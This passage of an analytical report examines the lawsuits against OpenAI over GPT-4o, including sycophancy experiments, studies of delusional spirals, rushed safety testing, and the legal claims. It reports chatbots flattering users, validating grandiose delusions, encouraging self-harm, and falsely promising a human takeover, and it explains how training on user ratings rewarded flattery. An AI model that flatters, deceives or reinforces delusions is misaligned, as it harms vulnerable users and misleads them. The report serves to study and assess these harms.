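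These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. Adler's chart gives no rates for ordinary conversations, other users or other chatbots, and no estimate of how often the classifiers are wrong. He acknowledges in the caption that the rate varied between Brooks's own conversations. Someone planning a wedding with ChatGPT might also get constant positivity in most replies. The missing rates also weaken the lawyers' claim about detection, because classifiers that flag most harmless chats would be no use for detecting harmful ones. OpenAI could presumably supply these rates from its own data. Without them, the analysis confirms that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks relentlessly, which is already clear from the transcript, but doesn't show how unusual that was.

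### Experiments on sycophancy

The best experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). On average, the 11 models tested, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Heavy agreement was therefore common across the industry, and Adler's classifiers might well have flagged many ordinary conversations.

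Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants, registering their analysis plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to receive either a sycophantic reply, which endorsed their behaviour, or one that disapproved of it. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of sycophancy in scale points and as a percentage.

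| Participants | Task | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagine a dispute; read one reply in a warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| 801 | The same, but told that the reply came from a person or from an AI | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| 800 | Discuss a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight turns | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

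Participants were randomly assigned, so the replies caused these differences. Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were about 13% more willing to come back for advice, which supports the lawyers' claim that flattery keeps people using the product. The effects held after the team controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI.

The lawyers say human-like language makes flattery more powerful, but a warm tone made no significant difference to participants' judgments in the first experiment. That experiment used a single reply to an imagined dispute, so it can't rule out an effect that builds up over months of intimate conversation.

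These results fall well short of showing the harms alleged in the lawsuits. The participants were discussing quarrels, and growing surer that you were right in an argument is very different from believing you have broken the world's encryption. The effects were also smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to real use. The experiments used a disapproving reply as the comparison, so they do not show the effect relative to a neutral one.

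In paragraph 84 of the complaint, Brooks's lawyers wrongly describe this work as "OpenAI's own research" on its users. The passage follows the abstract of a preprint almost word for word. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released that preprint under the same title in October, when they had run two of the three experiments. All six authors were at Stanford or Carnegie Mellon. The mistake matters because a finding by OpenAI would suggest that the company knew of the danger, while an outside paper released five months after Brooks's crisis is not evidence of what OpenAI knew in May.

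### Chatbots and delusions

No one has run an equivalent experiment on delusions, since it would mean deliberately encouraging them. Instead, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user is an ideal reasoner who revises each belief by exactly the amount the evidence warrants, and their simulated chatbot tends to supply evidence that confirms what the user already suspects. Even this user can spiral into confidence in a false belief, and varying the chatbot's sycophancy shows that sycophancy drives the effect. So the mechanism the lawyers describe does not require a user who is ill or foolish, though a simulation can't show how often it operates in real people.

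*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of real conversations. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, labeled the messages with a language model, and checked a sample by hand. Where they could identify the chatbot's model, it was mostly GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

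The pattern closely resembles the complaints, but the sample would tend to produce that result because many participants came from a support group for people who believe chatbots harmed them. The study also had no comparison group. Moore and colleagues thank Allan Brooks for helping them contact participants, and OpenAI's lawyers will probably raise this. The researchers also disclose a gift from OpenAI.

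A rival explanation is that people who are already becoming ill use chatbots more, and that the chatbot only repeats what they tell it. Psychiatrists have long known that radio and television can supply the content of a delusion without causing it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two explanations using logs from what appear to be the same 19 people. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then modelled the odds that the next message would do so. In the model, each delusional message adds to a running total of influence, which shrinks by a constant proportion with each turn. The user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages as well as their own.

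When the team removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the statistical model fitted the logs much worse. The test statistic was 2,988, and about 16 would have been significant at the 0.001 level. Users had a stronger immediate influence on the chatbot than it had on them (coefficients of 5.68 and 1.25), but their influence faded faster. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest when accumulated over time. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, much as Askell described and Brooks found.

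This is evidence, but not proof, that the chatbot does more than echo the user. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that one thing can predict another without causing it. Suppose a user is becoming manic and the chatbot only reflects it. Because the labels capture the user's state imperfectly, the chatbot's reply may contain extra information about how ill the user is. The reply would then help predict the user's next message without having influenced it.

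Evidence about who is affected is thinner. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 survey accounts of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners or others close to the user. Delusions appeared in 55.1% of the accounts, and most of those involved grandiose beliefs, like Brooks's and Irwin's. Only 32.4% of the accounts mentioned earlier mental illness, and 5.9% earlier psychosis. That fits poorly with the view that chatbots only affect people who are already ill, but the accounts may leave out a person's history, and a first episode can begin without any warning in the record. Moore and colleagues also mention a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health.

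Severe cases seem to be rare in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though Claude did validate stories of persecution and grandiose identities. The figure is for a different product from GPT-4o. It also counts conversations rather than people, so it understates the share of people affected if the danger builds up over weeks. Morrin and colleagues (2026) make the clinical case in *JMIR Mental Health* that risk in chatbot use develops over time and that safety tests should reflect this.

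Brooks's lawyers also propose that chatbots disturb dopamine signalling, which makes users attach great significance to trivial things. Psychiatrists call this aberrant salience. The research the lawyers cite on it concerns schizophrenia and people at risk of psychosis. Their footnote for the claim that chatbot use produces the same disturbance cites a 2012 paper, published a decade before ChatGPT existed. This is the weakest part of their scientific case, and their other scientific arguments do not depend on it.

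The rival explanation is credible in Irwin's case. He sent 467 messages on 18 and 19 May and had not slept in days. Frantic activity and lost sleep are classic signs of mania, so the heavy messaging that his lawyers blame on ChatGPT could also be a symptom. But he had no psychiatric history, and ChatGPT had been praising his theories for weeks before his family noticed anything odd. Both explanations may be partly right, if an illness began on its own and the flattery made it worse.

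This explanation fits Brooks less well. He kept doubting the theory, and gave it up after another chatbot contradicted it. Psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence, so "delusional disorder" may be the wrong name for what happened to him. But that he gave up the belief so easily is also a reason to think ChatGPT's assurances had been sustaining it.

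## How GPT-4o was tested, released and changed

The lawyers trace ChatGPT's flattery to OpenAI's decision, a year before most of these conversations, to launch GPT-4o early. In Allan Brooks's amended complaint, his lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would show its new Gemini model on 14 May, and then moved GPT-4o's launch from later in the year to 13 May. They say OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time.

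### The evidence for a rushed launch

The one-week figure comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people told the Post that safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the May launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. One of them said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". Brooks's lawyers quote both remarks correctly but leave out the representative's view that a week was enough to complete the tests.

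The Post did not report that Altman overruled anyone, or that OpenAI had planned months of testing. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites a source who said the teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. By this account, safety staff pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Murati told them the date could not move. The same article describes Altman pushing out o1 over staff objections four months later. The lawyers may have combined the two episodes, or they may have a source they don't name. Altman could still have chosen the May date himself.

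The closest published basis for "months" is a comparison with GPT-4, an older model. TechBriefly (2025), summarising the Financial Times, reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some concerning capabilities only after two. That is a good argument against short testing in general, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ever scheduled months for GPT-4o. The alleged motive has better support, because sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI chose 13 May to draw attention away from Google's developer conference the next day.

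The lawyers also say the launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the day after it, but according to the Post he had been absent from the company since Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned days later and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His sentence began "over the past years" (Fortune, 2024), so he was describing a long decline rather than one launch. The lawyers also quote William Saunders, who called safety work "rushed and not very solid", but he had left in February 2024 and could not have seen the final tests.

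OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. The preparedness representative said that he and the company's leaders had agreed in April to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which his team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. His team also rehearsed the tests and booked evaluators in several cities in advance. His account conflicts with that of Kahn and colleagues, who report that OpenAI had not entirely finished or verified the testing by launch day, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe.

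### What the tests covered

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published nearly three months after the launch, describes testing that lasted longer than the disputed week, which was for the final round of catastrophic-risk tests. More than 100 outside testers tried to make versions of the model misbehave between early March and late June 2024. Some of that work came after the launch and concerned the voice mode, which OpenAI had held back.

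Those tests covered hacking, biological and similar weapons, the model's ability to act autonomously, and persuasion. Only persuasion comes close to what happened to Brooks. OpenAI measured how much articles and chatbots from GPT-4o shifted people's political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was more persuasive than the writers in three of twelve comparisons but not overall, and OpenAI rated the risk "medium". A source told Kahn and colleagues that a researcher later found the risk might be "high", a level at which OpenAI's rules barred release. OpenAI attributed that finding to a flaw in the later tests.

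OpenAI would have learned little about sycophancy even from a "high" score, because a persuasion test measures whether a model can move people towards a view they don't hold, whereas ChatGPT strengthened ideas that Brooks was already exploring.

GPT-4o also scored a perfect 1.0 for not giving unsafe answers about self-harm. Citing OpenAI's later description of its GPT-5 tests, Brooks's lawyers argue that this score came from questions asked in isolation. Such a test would miss what happened to Amaurie Lacey, who got dangerous information by rephrasing his request. The lawyers' claim that OpenAI tested safety "almost entirely" this way is too strong, because most outside testers held conversations of several turns, and self-harm was among their topics. But OpenAI reports no test that resembles weeks of daily use with stored memories, and none for sycophancy.

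Another passage in the same document may help the plaintiffs more than the remark about the party. OpenAI noted that testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". It also warned that a system that remembers key details about its users creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence", and promised further study. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory eight months later.

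In a follow-up that autumn, OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had tested an earlier model's answers about suicidal thoughts and found some disturbingly detailed.

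Running the same tests for more weeks in May 2024 would therefore probably not have caught the problem, but different tests might have. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

### The updates of spring 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. To train an update, OpenAI has the model write answers to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is a weighted combination of several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

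For the update of 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". As a hypothetical example, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the primary signal alone would favour the candid answer. If both signals count equally, the candid answer averages 0.6 and the flattering one 0.7, so training favours the flattering one. OpenAI also found that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but found no evidence that they did so broadly.

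Before the release, OpenAI gave several candidate versions to small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the user data over its own experts. A week later it said this was "the wrong call".

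The employees' account is better evidence of OpenAI's motives than the lawyers' inference from ChatGPT's replies, because it describes managers weighing how often users came back against a specific warning about flattery. But it does not show that the managers wanted users to become dependent. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

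Users complained at once, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which it described as "more balanced". The rollback took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, a late-March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

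In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o "skewed" towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The statement covered only the April update, which was live for less than a week, but Brooks's lawyers quote it as though it described the model in general. Altman's remark would support their case better, because it also covers the version that was running when Brooks asked about pi.

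### The launch or the updates?

The earliest alleged harms began about eleven months after the launch. In the petition attached to the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers say that every case involves "the same version of that product". That is hard to reconcile with Brooks's complaint, in which they allege that "various model updates" had changed ChatGPT by May 2025.

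| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Events in the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | Shamblin, Brooks and Irwin are already users, without reported trouble |
| Late 2024 | | Shamblin's parents notice the change in his chats |
| Late March 2025 | OpenAI releases GG | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI extends memory; HH is live from 24–25 April until about 29 April | Irwin begins discussing physics |
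| May 2025 | GG is the default again | Brooks's three weeks; Irwin's first hospital stay |
| June to early August 2025 | | Lacey, Shamblin and Enneking die |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default | |

These dates make GG and the wider memory feature more likely causes than the launch or HH. Brooks and Irwin used ChatGPT without trouble for most of a year after GPT-4o came out, and HH was gone before Brooks's crisis began. Shamblin's case fits less well because his parents saw the change in him months before GG, though OpenAI had made other updates by then.

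Timing alone is weak evidence. By the lawyers' own figures, ChatGPT gained more than 200 million weekly users between March and August 2025. More people would have had a crisis while using it in those months even if the model had stayed the same.

The plaintiffs' best answer is that OpenAI repeatedly made the same mistake. It launched GPT-4o without tests for sycophancy or for very long conversations, and it still lacked a sycophancy test for releases the following April. If OpenAI had built both tests in 2024, it could have run them on every update, and GG and HH might have failed them. The plaintiffs can add that some alleged defects, such as the lack of a cut-off, did not depend on any update.

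This argument does not depend on Altman having overruled anyone or OpenAI having cancelled months of planned work. But it also makes the launch less important. If OpenAI should have tested its spring 2025 updates for sycophancy, it was at fault that spring however it had handled the launch. The later failure is also easier to prove, because OpenAI has admitted much of it in writing.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

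OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model was less flattering and challenged delusional ideas. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the same time, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation, which is where the plaintiffs say GPT-4o failed. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

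OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, including alerts to parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves. It also began searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm. That spring, when the seven people were using GPT-4o, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for users in distress.

In October OpenAI updated GPT-5 and said that undesired answers on mental health topics had fallen by 65–80%. OpenAI itself decided which answers counted as undesired and measured the drop.

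OpenAI had planned age checks for December 2025. In January 2026 it began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 so that ChatGPT can apply stricter rules. On 13 February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, the model named in the suits, from ChatGPT.

OpenAI was still under commercial pressure in October 2025, when Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

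### How many users are in crisis

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many of its 800 million weekly users show signs of serious distress. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, had conversations containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It separately estimated that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT.

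Brooks's lawyers cite the suicide figure accurately but wrongly say that the 560,000 people showed signs of "mania, psychosis or acute suicidal ideation". OpenAI counted suicidal users separately.

Neither number shows that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Among 800 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in any week, and the figures include users who were ill before they opened ChatGPT as well as any who became ill while using it. OpenAI also drew its sample after the release of GPT-5, so the figures don't describe the version Brooks used. Small errors can also distort estimates of rare conditions. If OpenAI's methods wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, that error alone would produce about 400,000 of the 560,000 cases. The methods could also have missed many people who were ill.

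OpenAI may already have better data. When it tests an update, some users get the new version while others keep the old one, so it could compare how often signs of psychosis appear in each group. If an update doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, groups of about 34,000 users each would usually be enough to detect the increase. But a trial of only a few days would miss delusions that take weeks to develop.

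## The legal claims, OpenAI's defence and the course of the cases

All seven suits are civil cases, so no prosecutor takes part and nobody can go to prison, even though the allegations Fortune (2025) listed include assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. For most of their claims, the plaintiffs only have to persuade a jury that their account is more likely true than not.

### What the plaintiffs must prove

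The lawyers listed each plaintiff's claims in their petition to the Superior Court of California. The last column gives the main things a plaintiff has to prove under California law.

| Claim | Cases | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability, design defect | All seven | ChatGPT is a product, its design was defective, and the defect was a substantial factor in the harm |
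| Strict product liability, failure to warn | All seven | OpenAI knew or could have known of a risk that ordinary users would not recognise, gave no adequate warning, and so caused harm |
| Negligence (design and warnings) | All seven | OpenAI owed users a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused harm |
| Negligence per se | The four deaths | OpenAI broke a law meant to prevent this kind of harm, and so caused it |
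| Wrongful death | The four deaths | A wrongful act caused the death, and close relatives suffered a loss |
| Unfair competition | All seven | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice cost the plaintiff money or property |

The petition also lists wrongful death among the claims of Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, who are both alive. This is probably a drafting error, because the lawyers leave both out of their count of the death claims.

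Under strict liability, the plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI's product was defective, but not that OpenAI was careless. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California has had two tests for a defective design. Under one, the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But the California Supreme Court limited it in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. ChatGPT's false promise to Zane Shamblin that a human was taking over seems to qualify, because people don't need technical knowledge to judge that a product should not invent emergency help, but how much a model should agree with its users is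 a more technical question.

For technical questions, juries use the risk-benefit test. The plaintiff must first show that the design caused the harm. OpenAI then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. ChatGPT's usefulness to hundreds of millions of people would not settle the matter, because the jury would be comparing it with a safer ChatGPT. If the alleged defect is the lack of a cut-off, for example, OpenAI would have to show that ending dangerous conversations, or a milder measure, would have done more harm than good.

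In the negligence claims, the jury judges the company's conduct, so the shortened pre-launch tests and the decision to trust user ratings over staff warnings matter most there. They also matter to the case against Altman personally, because a chief executive is liable only for wrongs he took part in or directed. The allegation that he "personally overruled" safety staff would help that case if the plaintiffs' lawyers could prove it.

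OpenAI's later safety changes may be more useful as evidence under strict liability than under negligence. California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using a defendant's later precautions to prove negligence, so that companies aren't discouraged from taking them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability for defective products. The plaintiffs could therefore cite parental controls or GPT-5's improved answers as evidence that a safer design was feasible, but only if their strict liability claims survive.

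Against the failure-to-warn claims, OpenAI could argue that it disclosed the risk of dependence in its 2024 report on GPT-4o. The plaintiffs would answer that hardly any users read such documents. They must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Allan Brooks has a good argument on this point because he asked more than 50 times whether his discovery was real.

### Negligence per se and the criminal law

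Negligence per se lets a plaintiff use another law to set the standard of conduct. The court presumes that OpenAI was negligent if the company broke a law, the breach caused the death, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm and to protect a group that included the person who died. OpenAI can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable company trying to obey the law would have done.

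All four death cases rely on California Penal Code § 401(a), which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. Shamblin's parents and the relatives of Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking can cite particular messages. Joe Ceccanti's wife has less evidence to cite, since he had stopped using ChatGPT before he died.

A language model can't commit a crime, so the families have to show that OpenAI or Altman acted "deliberately". That is difficult because nothing made public so far suggests that either wanted users to die. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide invoked the same statute against the musician Ozzy Osbourne and his record company. A California appeals court rejected the claim because the statute requires active and intentional participation in the suicide. ChatGPT's replies to Shamblin were far more personal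 than a song, but that doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended them.

Only Shamblin's parents add § 192(b), involuntary manslaughter, which covers some unintended deaths, including deaths caused by a serious lack of caution. This claim fits the theory of careless testing much better. But criminal negligence is harder to prove than ordinary negligence, so parents who could prove it would already have won their ordinary negligence claim. I think these criminal statutes add more to the suits' moral force than to their chance of success. The lawyers evidently disagree, because Tech Justice Law (2026) listed manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide among the claims when it announced three more suits in October 2026.

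### What the plaintiffs ask for

Tech Justice Law describes the Lacey suit as seeking money and an injunction, a court order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct. Kuznia and colleagues reported that the Shamblins want punitive damages and an order requiring ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm comes up. The order would also require OpenAI to alert a user's emergency contact when the user expresses suicidal thoughts, and to put safety disclosures in its marketing.

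Wrongful death damages compensate relatives for their own losses, such as the loss of companionship and financial support. The families are also bringing survival actions, in which they sue as successors on claims the dead could have brought themselves. In these cases, survival actions are also the usual way to get punitive damages, which require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The unfair competition claim can bring an injunction and the return of money, but not damages. For that claim, Brooks can at least show that he paid for a subscription after ChatGPT urged him to.

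OpenAI has made some changes that resemble the families' demands. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to be notified if the user may need support. The feature works only for people who set it up, and OpenAI could withdraw it, whereas an injunction would bind the company. OpenAI may also argue that retiring GPT-4o has made an injunction unnecessary, but the demands about emergency contacts and ending conversations concern ChatGPT whichever model runs it.

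### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

OpenAI's first statement on the seven suits was brief. Its fullest public defence is in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, filed on 25 November 2025. OpenAI and Altman denied the allegations and, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, raised defences including lack of causation, misuse, shared fault and Section 230, a federal law that protects internet companies. Some of these defences would apply better than others to the seven cases.

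#### Cause and earlier illness

OpenAI wrote that a full reading of Adam Raine's chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company cited his statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the family's complaint contained "selective portions of his chats". It gave the court the full transcripts under seal. By 17 December the Raines had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what to make public.

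Earlier illness is not a complete defence. The plaintiffs have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only one. A defendant is also liable for injuring a fragile person even if a healthier one would have been unharmed.

A further problem for the plaintiffs is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a California appeals court held that a negligent defendant is not liable for the suicide of someone who understood the act and could control the impulse. OpenAI could therefore use the Shamblins' evidence that their son was still undecided on his last night to argue that he was still able to choose. His parents' best reply is that his choice can hardly excuse OpenAI when its product was encouraging him to kill himself.

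OpenAI may also argue that it had no duty to rescue anyone. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal man to professional care. This defence would weaken complaints that no human stepped in, as in Enneking's case, more than allegations that ChatGPT itself made things worse.

Even if OpenAI loses on causation, it can ask the jury to divide the blame. If a jury valued the grief and lost companionship of Ceccanti's wife at $5 million and put 40% of the fault on the health centre that released him, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million of that sum, even though she has not sued the centre in this case.

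#### The terms of use

OpenAI also attributed Adam's death to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit asking about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

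I find this the least persuasive of OpenAI's defences. Misuse excuses the maker of a defective product only if the misuse was not reasonably foreseeable, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's answers about self-harm before releasing it. The rule against such questions also suggests that the company expected them. California law lets the heirs of a minor who has died cancel most of the minor's contracts, which may help Lacey's father if that law applies. The rule on parental consent is irrelevant to the other six, who were adults, and the rule on self-harm has little to do with Brooks's questions about mathematics.

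#### Referrals to help

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. If the transcripts support this, it is harder to claim that the chatbot simply pushed him towards death. But the count doesn't cover what else ChatGPT wrote in the same conversations, and a referral is less useful if the next reply helps with the suicide plan. According to the Raines' complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as their son did, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

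OpenAI would have more trouble making this argument about Shamblin, given how late the crisis line number appeared on his last night.

#### Product or service

Strict liability applies to products. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service. The families say that ChatGPT's design choices are product defects. Precedent favours OpenAI, since courts have usually treated software as a service. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court applying California law refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms. But the judges suggested that software might be different if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

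The most prominent ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which the same law groups had brought over Sewell Setzer's death. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the mother's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which courts ask whether a feature works like something product liability law already covers, such as a warning or a safeguard.

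Under that approach, having memory on by default and the missing cut-off look like product features. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it consists of what ChatGPT writes. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI trained the model to be sycophantic, which is a design choice regardless of the topic. OpenAI can reply that a complaint about flattery concerns the words ChatGPT produces.

Losing this argument would weaken the plaintiffs' cases but not end them. In October 2023, Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge in charge of California's coordinated cases on social media addiction, dismissed the product liability claims but let negligence claims continue. One of those cases, *KGM v. Meta*, later ended in a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. The firm co-led that trial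 and also represents the Shamblins.

#### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why social networks are rarely liable for their users' posts. But the messages in these suits came from ChatGPT. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI at least helped to create the messages, so Section 230 would not cover them. OpenAI could reply that the model builds its answers from the user's prompts and from text other people wrote. That argument seems weak for a message such as "I'm not here to stop you". Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the *Garcia* case.

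The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is a stronger defence. In their petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted that OpenAI would raise it in a demurrer, a motion arguing that a complaint states no valid claim even if every allegation is true. *McCollum* would help OpenAI here too, because the court held that the First Amendment protected Osbourne's songs. OpenAI could also argue that users have a right to receive information from a chatbot, even if the chatbot has no rights of its own.

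Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with the mother in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the decision. A California judge may find Conway's reasoning useful but doesn't have to follow it.

### The coordinated proceeding

On 14 November 2025, eight days after filing the suits, the lawyers petitioned to bring their seven cases and *Raine* before one judge. They estimated that trial preparation would involve terabytes of documents and depositions of at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If the cases stayed in separate courts, the same people might have to testify repeatedly, and judges might disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product.

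OpenAI supported the petition, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is the executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Edelson's firm represents both opponents. The Raines probably objected partly to avoid delay, since they had sued more than two months before the others and OpenAI had already answered their complaint. They also stood to lose control of their case to a larger group of lawyers.

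Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026. By then it covered twelve cases, including First County Bank's and three others filed in San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. Murphy stayed them all until a trial judge was assigned, which halted motions about evidence and challenges to the complaints. OpenAI had asked for a stay in a motion due for hearing on 19 February, so it got at least a temporary one without having to argue for it. Lawyers already disputing the exchange of evidence still had to try to reach agreement.

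National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) takes the order as a sign that AI litigation has moved from isolated complaints to large-scale product cases. That is right about scale, but Murphy decided only that the cases shared enough questions to be handled together, not whether any claim was valid. Coordination doesn't require a single trial, so a jury could still hear Shamblin's case separately from Brooks's.

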